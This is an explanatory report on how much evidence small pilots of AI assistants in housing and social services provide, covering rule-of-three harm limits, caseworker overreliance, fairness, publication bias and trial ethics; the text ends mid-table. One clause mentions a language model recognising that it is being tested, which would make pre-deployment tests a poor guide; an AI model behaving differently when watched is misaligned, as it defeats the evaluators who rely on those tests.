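Real pilots of such tools are about this size. According to Stanford Law School, the British charity Citizens Advice tried its assistant Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks and measured accuracy, time saved and advisers' opinions. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The company Nava built the chatbot and employs some of the researchers. About 65 percent of the caseworkers with access used it, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or at most about 560 in total.

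Wilder and Zhou want researchers to confine a pilot's main claims to feasibility, and medicine has a similar rule. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) advises against using a pilot trial to formally test whether a treatment works, and recommends building in a way to decide whether to proceed to a larger trial. Many researchers ignore this advice. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticizes studies labelled as pilots only because they are small or took place at one centre, with no clear plan for a main study.

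A pilot can be very useful when it fails. The Ministry of Justice's *Early Legal Advice Pilot final evaluation* describes a scheme in Manchester and Middlesbrough that offered up to three hours of legal advice on housing, debt and benefits. A feasibility study had recommended a small randomized trial before a full one, and the small trial ran from November 2022 to March 2023. Legal Futures' *Government early legal advice pilot "helped five people"* reports that it never progressed to the full trial. One lesson was that many participants did not realise their problems were legal. The pilot provides almost no evidence on whether early advice prevents homelessness, but it probably kept the ministry from starting a large trial that few people would have joined.

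The housing office has likewise learned that its assistant runs on the office's computers and that workers are willing to use it. The pilot also had a good chance of exposing common faults, and one confirmed example would be enough to prove that a fault exists. If a fault affects one case in 100, at least one example will almost certainly turn up in 600 independent cases. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is about 45 percent.

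### No serious harm in 600 cases

Like an error-free test before deployment, a pilot without a harmful case still allows a true rate of up to about 3/n. The exact limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

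The approximation is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without a single death. For 600 cases the limit is 3/600, or 0.5 percent. The pilot is therefore consistent with the regional service giving seriously harmful advice in up to 500 cases a year. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the pilot cannot show this.

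The 600 cases are not fully independent, because each worker has habits in what they ask the assistant and how they use its answers. If the intracluster correlation is 0.05, the design effect for 50 cases per worker is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The pilot then provides about as much information as 600/3.45 = 174 independent cases, and the limit rises to 1.7 percent, or 1,700 cases a year.

This second limit is rough because a pilot without a harmful error provides no way to estimate how such errors cluster, so the correlation of 0.05 has to come from elsewhere. Sanders and Vallis (2024), in *Intra-Cluster Correlation Estimates for the Statistical Design of Trials in Household Homelessness*, found values from about 0.05 to 0.5 in England, but they measured how homelessness clusters within local authorities, not how advice errors cluster by worker. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be 2.9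 percent. The correlation for rare errors may also be lower than 0.05, which would move the limit towards 0.5 percent.

Errors can also cluster by type of case, since all 12 workers use the same software. If the assistant gets the law on joint tenancies wrong, it may give bad advice to every joint tenant, whichever worker they see. An office that saw no joint tenants in those three months would not detect the problem.

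All these limits assume that somebody would have noticed the harm. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied, and for how long. If the housing office noticed only half of the seriously harmful answers, the limit would double from 1.7 to 3.4 percent.

Some statisticians object that the rule of three ignores earlier evidence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that an analyst should combine the new data with what was already known, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose the vendor had tested the assistant on 200 old cases and found two seriously harmful answers. If those cases get full weight and the pilot counts as 174 cases, the best estimate is 2/374, or about 0.5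 percent, which is more useful than the zero that the pilot alone seems to suggest. A better record in earlier tests would give a lower estimate. The method depends on how relevant the earlier evidence is, and tests before deployment may be a poor guide if a language model recognises that it is being tested.

Clients also get harmful advice from workers who have no assistant, so the service may care more about whether the assistant reduces it. Suppose workers alone make a seriously harmful error in 2 percent of cases, and the assistant might cut that to 1 percent. The number of cases needed in each arm, for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, is:

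n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

If the assistant cut the rate of harmful errors from 2% to 1%, a pilot with 300 cases in each arm would have about six such errors without the assistant and three with it. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the researchers randomized workers instead of cases, and each worker handled 50 cases, they would need about 8,000 cases per arm to detect this reduction reliably.

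Drug researchers plan for the same difficulty. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, aimed to include 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to develop them, so they added comparison groups to find out whether the drug raised the number.

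### Whether workers catch the errors

The housing office relied on its workers to notice bad advice, but an experiment gives reason to doubt that they would. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group saw only the questions. The others also saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 percent.

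Caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly on their own and about 76 percent when at least 96 percent of the suggestions were right. But wrong suggestions misled them. On questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw it scored about 19 percent, compared with 38 percent for the control group. On the easiest of these questions, the score fell from 75 to 30 percent, so many of the people misled would probably have answered correctly without the suggestion.

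The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also did not follow a poor chatbot's suggestions noticeably less often than a good one's.

Caseworkers might notice more or fewer bad answers at work than in the experiment. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker with a real client can check a manual or ask a colleague. But a busy caseworker may check less than someone taking a test. Still, the result makes the pilot's clean record much less reassuring. If the housing workers noticed only one seriously harmful answer in five, the limit of 1.7 percent would become 8.6 percent. The office could avoid this problem by having an independent expert review all 600 cases, which would take about 300 hours at half an hour each.

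Such a review could show that oversight is failing, if the expert finds harmful advice that workers passed on to clients, but not that good oversight will last. The 12 workers were using a new tool and knew that people were interested in how they used it. In the Los Angeles pilot, use of the chatbot declined within 14 weeks, and checking may decline too. Citizens Advice required a supervisor to review every answer from Caddy, so the results reflect the assistant and the supervisor together. An office that later drops the supervisor's review to save money cannot rely on them.

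Worker approval is not sufficient evidence either. Even when every suggestion was correct, participants in the experiment answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, because they often rejected the suggestions. Staff might therefore like a tool and use it every day but still misjudge when to follow it and when to overrule it.

### Aims and small groups

The pilot provides better evidence on whether the assistant pursues the office's aim, because that aim is relevant in nearly every case. Suppose an expert finds that the advice gave proper priority to keeping the client's current home in 540 of the 600 cases, or 90 percent. If we treat the 600 cases as equivalent to 174 independent ones, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 94 percent. This estimate is precise enough to be useful, but it applies only to this office's clients and to the aim as the expert understood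 it.

Fairness is much harder to assess, because a pilot contains few members of most groups. Suppose 24 of the 600 clients had recently left foster care and none of them received seriously harmful advice. The exact upper limit on the rate of such advice for a group of 24 is still about 12 percent. If the true rate were one in 20, there would be a 29 percent chance of seeing no case among the 24. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups as well as whole samples. A vendor that reports "no harm in any group" should therefore give a limit for each group.

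Measuring a more common outcome does not help much with a group this small. If half of all clients normally resolve their problem within a month, the gap between the care leavers and everyone else would have to be about 29 percentage points for the pilot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The pilot would probably miss a gap of ten points, even though a gap that size would matter a great deal to the people affected.

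Changing one detail of a case, as Rickman did with gender, can answer part of the question with less effort. Gosciak and colleagues changed the client's age or gender in questions where this did not affect the correct answer, and found no significant effect on the caseworkers' accuracy. Such a test cannot show whether care leavers have kinds of housing problems that the assistant handles badly.

### Effects on clients

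Without a comparison group, the housing pilot provides hardly any evidence that clients were better off. If the office had used the assistant in a random half of the 600 cases, it could have measured a large effect on a frequent outcome. For an outcome that half of clients normally reach, such as resolving the problem within a month, it could have reliably detected a difference of at least about 11 percentage points. Randomizing workers instead, to avoid contamination between the groups, would raise that minimum to about 24 points.

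The workers' own impressions cannot replace such a comparison. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) cites a randomized trial in which experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent more productive, when they had taken 19 percent longer. People's difficulty in judging their own speed does not depend on the tool's version, although coding tools have improved greatly since the trial.

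A trial under way in London gives an idea of the scale needed to measure effects on homelessness. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice* describes Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives residents advice and drafts letters to landlords. Southwark Council identifies residents who might benefit, and a randomly chosen half are offered the chatbot. Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention* gives the planned size as about 9,000 households, 15 times the number of cases in the invented pilot. The trial measures whether the council comes to owe the household a homelessness duty, a legal obligation to help people who are homeless or about to be. The researchers expect results in spring 2027.

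Even 9,000 households may be too few if most people ignore the offer. If the council would normally owe a duty to 10 percent of these households, the trial could reliably detect a fall of about 1.8 percentage points at the smallest. If only a quarter of the households offered the chatbot used it, the rate among those users would have to drop from 10 to about 3 percent to lower the rate for the whole group by that much. An office with 600 cases could not realistically measure an effect like this.

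Three months is also too short to learn whether results last. It does not cover both a winter and a summer, and probably does not include a change in benefit rules or a model update. A rapid decline would show up, as the falling use in Los Angeles did, but the absence of one does not show whether results would hold over the following year.

### Isolating the alignment method

If the pilot had included a randomized comparison with no assistant, and clients had done much better with the assistant, that would be evidence about the whole system rather than the fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, the service would need an ablation arm, in which workers get the same screen, instructions and training session, but the model without the fine-tuning. Workers should not know which version they have, because knowing could lead them to trust one more than the other.

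Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial of this kind with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. One group practised mathematics with a standard chat interface to GPT-4. A second used GPT-4 with safeguards. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes these as input from teachers and a design that gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI.

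| | Standard version | Version with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Grades during practice, compared with no AI | 48 percent higher | 127 percent higher |
| Grades afterwards, without AI | 17 percent lower | Most of this harm avoided |

The trial could show that the safeguards prevented harm only because it also tested the standard version of the AI tutor. If it had compared only the safeguarded version with no AI, it would have found little lasting difference, and readers might have concluded that AI tutors have no lasting effect and that the safeguards were unnecessary. The trial tested the safeguards as a package, so it cannot separate the effect of the teachers' input from the effect of the hints.

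Every student gets an exam grade, and the effects on grades were large. An ablation arm needs far more cases when the outcome is a rare harm. Suppose workers make seriously harmful errors in 2 percent of cases when working alone, 1.5 percent with the plain model and 1 percent with the fine-tuned one. Detecting the difference between the two versions would take about 7,700 cases per arm, or about 23,000 in total with a third arm that has no assistant. The housing office would take almost ten years to supply that many cases, though 20 offices of its size could do so in about six months. Expert review of every case would take around 11,600 hours.

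Using the plain version in one arm also raises an ethical objection, because it may be more dangerous. The vendor's general safeguards can stay on in both arms, so that only the method under test differs. If this is still unacceptable, the office can run the plain version in the background on the same cases, without showing workers its answers, and ask experts to compare the two sets of advice without knowing which is which. Suppose that in 40 cases only the fine-tuned version followed the office's priorities, and in 15 cases only the plain version did. If the method made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times, assuming that the cases are independent. A single office could manage this comparison. Such a result would show that fine-tuning improved the advice, but not that workers acted on the better advice or that clients gained from it.

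### Carrying the result to another office

Closely related risk scores produced different results in two Colorado counties, so a good result at one site may not hold at another. The regional service needs to compare four things before it relies on the pilot.

One is the clients. Suppose the assistant gave good advice in 95 percent of simple rent-arrears cases and 75 percent of cases that also involved immigration status. At the pilot office, 80 percent of cases were simple:

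0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91 percent

At an office where only 40 percent of cases are simple, the expected figure is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75 = 83 percent. This adjustment is easy, but it assumes that the assistant does as well on each type of case at this office as it did at the pilot office. It also requires enough pilot cases of each type, and it doesn't work for types that were absent from the pilot.

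The workers and the support they get may also differ between a pilot and later use. *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, a review of health studies, warns that an intervention may fail later if its pilot depended on highly skilled staff or extensive support that the next phase lacks. In *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials*, researchers who had developed programmes against childhood obesity mostly agreed that pilots could exaggerate effects. They blamed motivated participants, highly trained staff, missing control groups and their own close control of the work. They recommended running the pilot under the conditions of the larger trial, for example with ordinary classroom teachers delivering the programme. For the housing assistant, that would mean choosing an average office and having the service's usual trainers introduce the tool.

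Chen and colleagues found that caseworkers at the Los Angeles organisations used the chatbot more where intake was rapid than in programmes that work with clients over a long period. The heaviest users were at sites with active training, encouragement from managers and support from colleagues. An office without these might buy the same chatbot and find that few caseworkers use it.

Capacity matters because advice often works only if someone else has help to give. An assistant may correctly tell clients to apply to an emergency rent fund, but that advice achieves less if the fund at the new site is empty, or if 20 offices start sending clients to a fund that one office used before.

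Finally, the software version and the rules have to match those in the pilot. Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, gave harmful advice after its operator had added a feature that the trial never tested. Local law can change the correct answer even if the software stays the same. Gosciak and colleagues wrote their questions for California's food assistance programme and note that its rules can change. The new office can check for both problems with little effort by running the assistant on its own past cases, but differences in workers and capacity will mostly appear only once the assistant is in use.

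### Adding up small pilots

Defenders of pilots can fairly reply to much of this that nobody has to rely on one office. Dozens of agencies are trying similar tools, and their combined results could provide strong evidence. Iqbal Dhaliwal and Michael Hou of J-PAL make a related proposal in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They want adopters, technology companies and donors to pay for independent, rigorous evaluations of AI in social programmes, and to draw lessons from several studies together.

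The arithmetic supports the reply. Ten pilots like the invented one would contain 6,000 cases, equivalent to about 1,740 independent cases. If none included seriously harmful advice, the upper limit on its rate would fall from 1.7 to about 0.17 percent. For the roughly 240 care leavers among them, the limit would fall from 12 to 1.2 percent. The limits would fall by less if errors also cluster by office. Ten offices would also show how much results vary from place to place, which one office cannot show however many cases it has. Ten pilots would still be far too few for very rare harms, since it would take about 170 such pilots without a single event to put the limit below one in 10,000.

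Results from several pilots can be pooled only if the pilots measure the same thing. They must use the same version of the assistant, or versions similar enough to treat as one, define serious harm the same way, and review cases equally thoroughly. Pooling reduces chance errors but not a bias that all the pilots share. For example, if every office relies on its own workers to notice bad advice, running more pilots won't reveal the errors that workers tend to miss.

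Selective reporting can make pooled evidence misleading. Suppose 20 offices each try the assistant in 600 independent cases, and it gives seriously harmful advice in 0.2 percent of them. By chance, about six offices will see no serious harm. If only those six publish, readers will find 3,600 cases without serious harm and calculate an upper limit of 0.08 percent, less than half the true rate. This can happen without dishonesty, since vendors tend to write case studies about satisfied customers, and a council that drops a tool after a bad month may see no reason to say so publicly. If all 20 offices reported, readers would see about 24 harmful cases in 12,000 and estimate the rate correctly.

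Estimates of benefit have the same problem. *RCTs to scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, examines nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation words a letter or presents a choice. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points across all 126 trials, including unpublished ones, run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The paper attributes about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power. A collection of small published successes is therefore likely to exaggerate the benefit.

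Nudges did work in the complete set of trials, so pooling is worth doing if everyone can see which studies are missing. Agencies could preregister each pilot and publish the result whatever it is, which would let an analyst count the pilots with no published result. When vendors choose the case studies, there is no list of all the pilots that were run, and adding more case studies does not make the average more trustworthy.

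### The claims and the studies they need

The table applies to the invented housing pilot and assumes that an independent expert reviewed its cases.

| Claim | What this one pilot supports | Further study needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: the advice follows the office's priorities | It usually does, for this office's clients | Expert review at offices with different clients |
| Rules: serious harm is rare | A single harmful case would prove a fault; seeing none still allows a rate of about 1.7 percent | About 2,300 cases per arm to show a fall from 2 to 1 percent; 30,000 independent cases without harm to put the rate below 1 in 10,000 |
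| Fairness: it treats groups fairly | Only very large gaps would be visible for small groups | Tests that change one detail of a case, and larger samples of small groups from many offices |
| Oversight: workers correct it | They can, and the review may find errors they missed | Stored cases with planted errors, repeated after months of routine use |
| Outcome: clients are better off | Very little without a comparison group; with a random one, a large effect on a frequent outcome | A randomized trial with thousands of households and long follow-up |
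| Stability: the results last | A rapid decline would be visible | Monitoring, and new tests after each update |
| The fine-tuning caused the result | Nothing, because every worker had the fine-tuned version | An ablation arm, or at least a background comparison of the two versions' advice |
| The result holds at other offices | The assistant is worth trying where clients, workers, capacity and version are similar | A trial or a set of registered pilots across varied offices |

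## How much evidence is enough to deploy

The regional housing service would need years to run every study needed to support its claims about the AI assistant, and tenants need advice in the meantime. Like almost every agency considering such a tool, it has to decide on incomplete evidence. Some people would make it wait for a trial showing that clients benefit. Some would require stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm, and others would let the service start now and learn from use. Still others argue that certain uses of AI should not go ahead even after a good trial.

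### Proof of benefit first

The case for health-style proof is that clients cannot protect themselves from a bad tool. Unlike a patient, who can usually refuse a drug or ask another doctor, a parent cannot choose a different child protection agency. Many clients also do not know that software has influenced their case. The agency should therefore find out whether a tool is bad before using it on them.

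Past technologies also give reason for caution. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Iqbal Dhaliwal and Michael Hou list several that fell short of their promoters' claims, including cheap laptops for schoolchildren, text reminders to take medicine, and smokeless stoves. In its playbook, J-PAL, where both work, asks organisations to settle how an AI tool is supposed to improve people's lives, whether they can realistically run the programme, and how they would expand it. J-PAL proposes randomized evaluations to inform all three decisions, for example by comparing the tool with an alternative that uses no AI. J-PAL's *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* reports that a dozen such projects are under way.

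Dhaliwal and Hou want independent evaluations to run while programmes grow, so agencies would not have to wait as long as a drug company must. *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*, by IDinsight, a research organisation that evaluates development programmes, is somewhat stricter. It calls for rigorous evidence before anyone scales these tools widely, though that standard would still allow a small start.

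The best objection to requiring a trial before deployment is that, if the tool works, families go without its benefits during the trial. Most current agency practices have never passed such a trial either. Los Angeles, for example, ranked homeless people for years with a survey that missed much of their vulnerability. Requiring proof only for AI tools favors existing practices, however poor they are.

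England is spending £24 million on testing educational technology in more than 1,000 schools and colleges. In *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession*, Leaton Gray (2026) accepts that trials can answer questions about effectiveness rigorously, but argues that they push aside questions about childhood, relationships and inequality. An AI tool may help a child finish a task but take away the chance to learn to do it alone. In social work, a trial of a note-taking tool might measure hours saved but not whether parents speak less freely when a machine is recording. Researchers could measure both if they thought to, but a trial lasting a few months could not show whether new social workers ever learn to write up a difficult case.

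### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

A less demanding rule is to require more evidence where more could go wrong. NICE already does this for digital health products. *Evaluation strategy 2025 to 2029*, from England's Department for Education, applies a similar principle to policies in general. Complex, costly and untested policies tend to need an external evaluation, while small, routine ones that have already been tested may need only a light check.

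An agency should judge the stakes of an AI tool by what happens to a client when the output is wrong and how many clients it affects, not by the tool's cost. The Colorado risk score was cheap, yet it influenced which families got a visit from an investigator. A cheap tool can also spread quickly. Parker reports that 85 local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool in 2025, so a rare error in its notes could affect many people, and some of those notes may later become evidence in court.

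The agency should also ask whether it could undo the damage. Switching off software is easy, unless the agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Repairing the harm to a client can be much harder. An agency can pay a delayed benefit later, though the family may have gone hungry in the meantime, but it cannot restore the time a child lost with their parents during months of separation.

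Critics can fairly object that the agency that wants a tool will also judge its stakes. Several US federal agencies, for example, decided that their own systems were not high-impact. The rule would be harder to evade if someone outside the project assigned the category and published the reasons, and if unfamiliar uses started in a high-stakes category.

### Deploy and learn

The British government favours moving faster. According to the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), the prime minister expects government to "move quickly, learn from experience and scale what works". The Cabinet Office's evaluation strategy for 2026 to 2030 promotes "test and learn" methods for policies that change quickly.

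Supporters of this view point out that present services harm people every day through delays, missed dangers and tired staff. They also argue that a model may be out of date by the time a trial's results are published, as happened with the Kenyan clinic trial. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* suggests that organisations often have to learn about users while developers are still changing the model, and that evaluators can help most by interpreting partial signals.

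Studies of older models are only partly out of date, because some of their findings are mainly about people and may still hold for newer models. Los Angeles caseworkers followed wrong suggestions from a chatbot. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it would not make caseworkers better at spotting those that remain.

A bigger problem is that agencies do not automatically learn from using a tool. *Do we need a 'What Works Centre' for public sector AI?* (Parker, 2025) quotes a parliamentary committee's finding that the UK government has "no systematic mechanism" for gathering and sharing lessons from its pilots. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) reports the institute's warning that government also lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI works.

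According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch large-scale programmes with uncertain effects than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them, partly because politicians like to show they can act. Once everyone has the tool, there is no comparison group left. An agency that wants to learn from a deployment should decide in advance what it will measure, which groups it will compare, and what result would make it stop.

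### Two proposals for gathering evidence faster

To reconcile speed with rigour, a working group of the Department for Education's Science Advisory Council set out eight principles for cases where technology changes faster than research can give definitive answers (*Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology*, Department for Education, 2026). Donald, who chairs the council, explains in *AI and Inequalities in Schools* (2026) that the principles cover how to combine different sources of evidence, assess their limits and update conclusions as findings arrive, a process called "Bayesian Evidence Accumulation". Donald adds that any such framework should include a check on whether a tool works differently for disadvantaged groups.

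"Bayesian" refers to a rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if the tool helps / chance of this result if it does not)

Suppose a council thinks a tool has a 30 percent chance of helping clients. An uncontrolled pilot with keen staff might look good 90 percent of the time if the tool helps and 60 percent of the time if it does not, so a good result raises the probability only to 39 percent. A randomized trial might give a favourable result 80 percent of the time if the tool helps and 5 percent if it does not, so a favourable result would raise the probability to 87 percent. A second uncontrolled pilot adds even less than the first, because whatever inflated the first result probably inflates the second too. Updating this way lets an agency use weak evidence without treating it as strong, but somebody still has to decide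 how high the probability must be to justify deployment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a centre for AI in public services, similar to Britain's What Works Centres, which collect evidence on policies in areas such as education and crime prevention. The new centre would start from problems such as slow benefit assessments, compare AI with other ways of solving them, assess value for money, and keep a public record of what agencies have tried. The institute also recommends that councils specify the outcomes they expect when they buy a transcription tool, as Health Business reports in *AI transcription in social work saving time*.

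Such a centre would help most with work that individual councils do badly. At present no council can look up how competing note-taking tools compare on bias or accuracy, and 40 small pilots do not provide that comparison. But a centre for AI would begin with very few studies, while NICE can draw on hundreds of thousands. It would need money to commission trials, and councils would have to report failures to it as well as successes.

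### Uses that a good trial cannot justify

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They checked eight influential examples, including Allegheny's screening tool, for seven flaws. The flaws included predicting the wrong thing, performing worse for some groups, and giving people no effective way to contest a decision. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer or agency justifies them, and provide 27 questions that a justification should answer.

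This argument allows exceptions. Much of it rests on these systems failing to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their makers promise, and good evidence could show that a particular system does deliver them. Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. They set a higher bar when a public body makes the decision, people cannot go elsewhere, the consequences are severe, and the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. A decision to investigate a family meets all four conditions.

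Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality* covers the Allegheny tool, homeless services in Los Angeles and welfare applications in Indiana. Eubanks argues that such systems extend an old practice of monitoring and punishing poor people. She asks whether a tool gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether the public would tolerate it if it were aimed at anyone else. Researchers cannot answer either question by counting hospital visits in a trial.

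An invented example from Wang and colleagues shows why a good result might not be enough. A state drops its minimum driving age and uses a model to predict which applicants will have accidents. It expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10 percent more of them. The safety gains soon shrink. Even if they lasted, a teenager whom the model rejected, perhaps partly because of where the family lives, would get no explanation and so could not appeal effectively.

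Wang and colleagues recount how a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and left them with no recourse. The government resigned over the scandal. Social work researcher Aislinn Conrad wants families to know why an algorithm flagged them and to be able to contest the decision, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026). She would use AI in child welfare to find families housing and childcare, not to increase surveillance.

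The best argument against refusing these tools on principle is that people already make the same predictions without software. A call screener who has no score still guesses from a phone call whether a child is in danger, and a parent cannot inspect that guess. Children in Colorado seem to have been safer when teams had the score, and in Allegheny the racial gap in investigations narrowed. If those results are right, refusing the tools would leave some children in danger.

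Researchers also disagree about whether developers can fix bias. Dhaliwal and Hou write that good engineering can eliminate it. Wang and colleagues reply that adjusting an algorithm leaves the underlying injustice in place. The field evidence does not fully support either view, since the fairness gain disappeared in Amsterdam but partly lasted in Allegheny.

An agency should use evidence to judge whether a method is accurate, fair and beneficial. Before collecting any, it should have a legitimate aim, notify the people affected and provide a working appeal, because no trial result can replace these. Consent is more difficult because child protection agencies investigate families without it whether or not they use AI, so requiring consent to the AI score alone would achieve little. It makes more sense to ask whether the law permits the use and whether affected families had a real say in it.

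### The ethics of randomizing a service

Trials themselves raise an ethical problem. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* points out that randomization treats people in the same position differently. It is hard to justify giving money to only one of two equally poor households. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people who got nothing thought this was unfair.

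Medical ethicists answer this kind of objection with *equipoise*, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that a trial can be ethical if experts as a group are uncertain, even when an individual doctor prefers one treatment. This argument works better for AI tools than for cash, because reasonable people doubt whether a risk score helps a child, while hardly anyone doubts that money helps a poor household. Families in both arms of the Colorado trial also had the same team and the same chance of a visit, so nobody lost the ordinary service.

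Scarcity gives a second justification. When there are 100 flats and 300 equally eligible households, 200 households will go without however the agency chooses. Wang and colleagues recommend partial lotteries for some scarce resources, in which recipients are chosen at random from people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery gives them an equal chance and also produces a comparison group at no extra cost. The agency should draw lots only among people with similar needs, because it would be wrong to make someone in much greater danger than the rest rely on a lottery.

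How an agency handles consent should depend on what the trial changes. A worker can ask a client's permission to record a conversation and take notes by hand if the client refuses. But a parent under investigation may be afraid to refuse a risk score, so the agency can instead seek approval from an independent ethics committee, announce the trial publicly and consult families who have been through the system. When an agency does ask for consent, someone other than the client's caseworker should ask, and refusing must not affect the service.

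People may still object to a trial. *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (2019) summarises 16 studies by Michelle Meyer and colleagues with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a trial to find out which was better. In one scenario, a hospital could print a safety checklist on doctors' badges or hang it on the wall.

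Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a less surprising explanation. Suppose half of the public dislikes policy A and the other half dislikes policy B. Only half would object to each policy on its own, but everyone would object to a trial of both, because it includes a policy they dislike. When they corrected for this, the aversion to trials disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. Patrick Heck, Meyer and others then asked the same people about both the policies and the trial in the five studies in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), and found that people can object to a trial even when they approve of both policies.

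A team led by Mazar repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but concluded from six altered versions that experiment aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, question whether versions with so many changes can support that conclusion. The aversion seems real in some settings, but nobody can say with confidence how common it is in others.

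An agency that runs a trial should expect some objections and explain why it does not yet know which option is better. Objections alone do not show that a trial is unethical. In the talk *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argues that governments and other bodies with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment, because they impose their policies on people anyway.

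### A decision worked through

Suppose 1,000 households a month apply to a regional agency for emergency rent grants, and 20 percent of them soon lose their homes. A vendor offers a tool to choose who gets the grants. The agency thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the tool would prevent 20 evictions a month and a 30 percent chance that it would cause 30 more a month. It expects to replace the tool after three years.

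If the agency deploys now and never reviews the decision, it can expect to prevent 0.7 × 20 × 36 = 504 evictions and cause 0.3 × 30 × 36 = 324, a net reduction of 180.

In a six-month trial, the agency would randomly split applicants into two halves and give each half the same number of grants. The tool would choose the recipients in one half, and staff would choose them in the other. This example assumes that the trial costs as much as preventing 20 evictions by other means, and that the agency learns quickly who has lost their home. The agency would then adopt the tool if the tool's half had fewer evictions. With 3,000 households in each half, the agency would make the right choice about 98 percent of the time if the tool helps and more than 99 percent of the time if the tool does harm.

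| Choice | Calculation | Expected evictions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, whatever happens | 504 − 324 | 180 |
| Trial for six months, then decide | 15 during the trial + 410 from later use − 1 for adopting a harmful tool by mistake − 20 for the cost | 404 |
| Deploy now, and stop after six months if the tool is harmful | 504 − 54 | 450 |

The trial is expected to prevent 224 more evictions than deploying and never checking. But deploying at once is better than the trial if the agency would reliably notice the harm and stop within six months. The two options are equal if noticing and stopping takes about 11 months. Without a comparison group it could easily take longer, because staff might blame a rise in evictions on rents.

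The answer also depends on whether the agency can repair the harm. The calculation so far gives equal weight to causing an eviction and preventing one. If harms count more than about 2.7 times as much as benefits, the trial is better than deployment even when the agency could stop a harmful tool in six months. If harms count more than about 16 times as much, as they might for wrongly removing a child from their family, even the trial does more harm than good in expectation. The agency should then neither run the trial nor deploy the tool until safer tests have made it more confident.

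A trial is harder to justify in a small office because it has fixed costs. An office with 50 applicants a month would have 150 households in each half of its trial. It would reject a helpful tool a third of the time and adopt a harmful one about a quarter of the time. With the same fixed cost, the trial would lose the equivalent of about nine prevented evictions, while deploying now would gain nine. If 20 such offices ran one trial together, the expected gain would be about 20 per office.

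The 70 percent is a guess, and the vendor would probably give a higher figure. At 50 percent, deploying without the trial would cause an expected 180 evictions, while running the trial would still prevent about 257. Skipping the trial is riskier when an agency knows less about the tool.

### A graded scheme

The scheme below combines these arguments with the field evidence, and no official body has adopted it. It sets the minimum evidence for four uses, in addition to what the law requires.

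| Use | Before a pilot | Before wider use | To continue |
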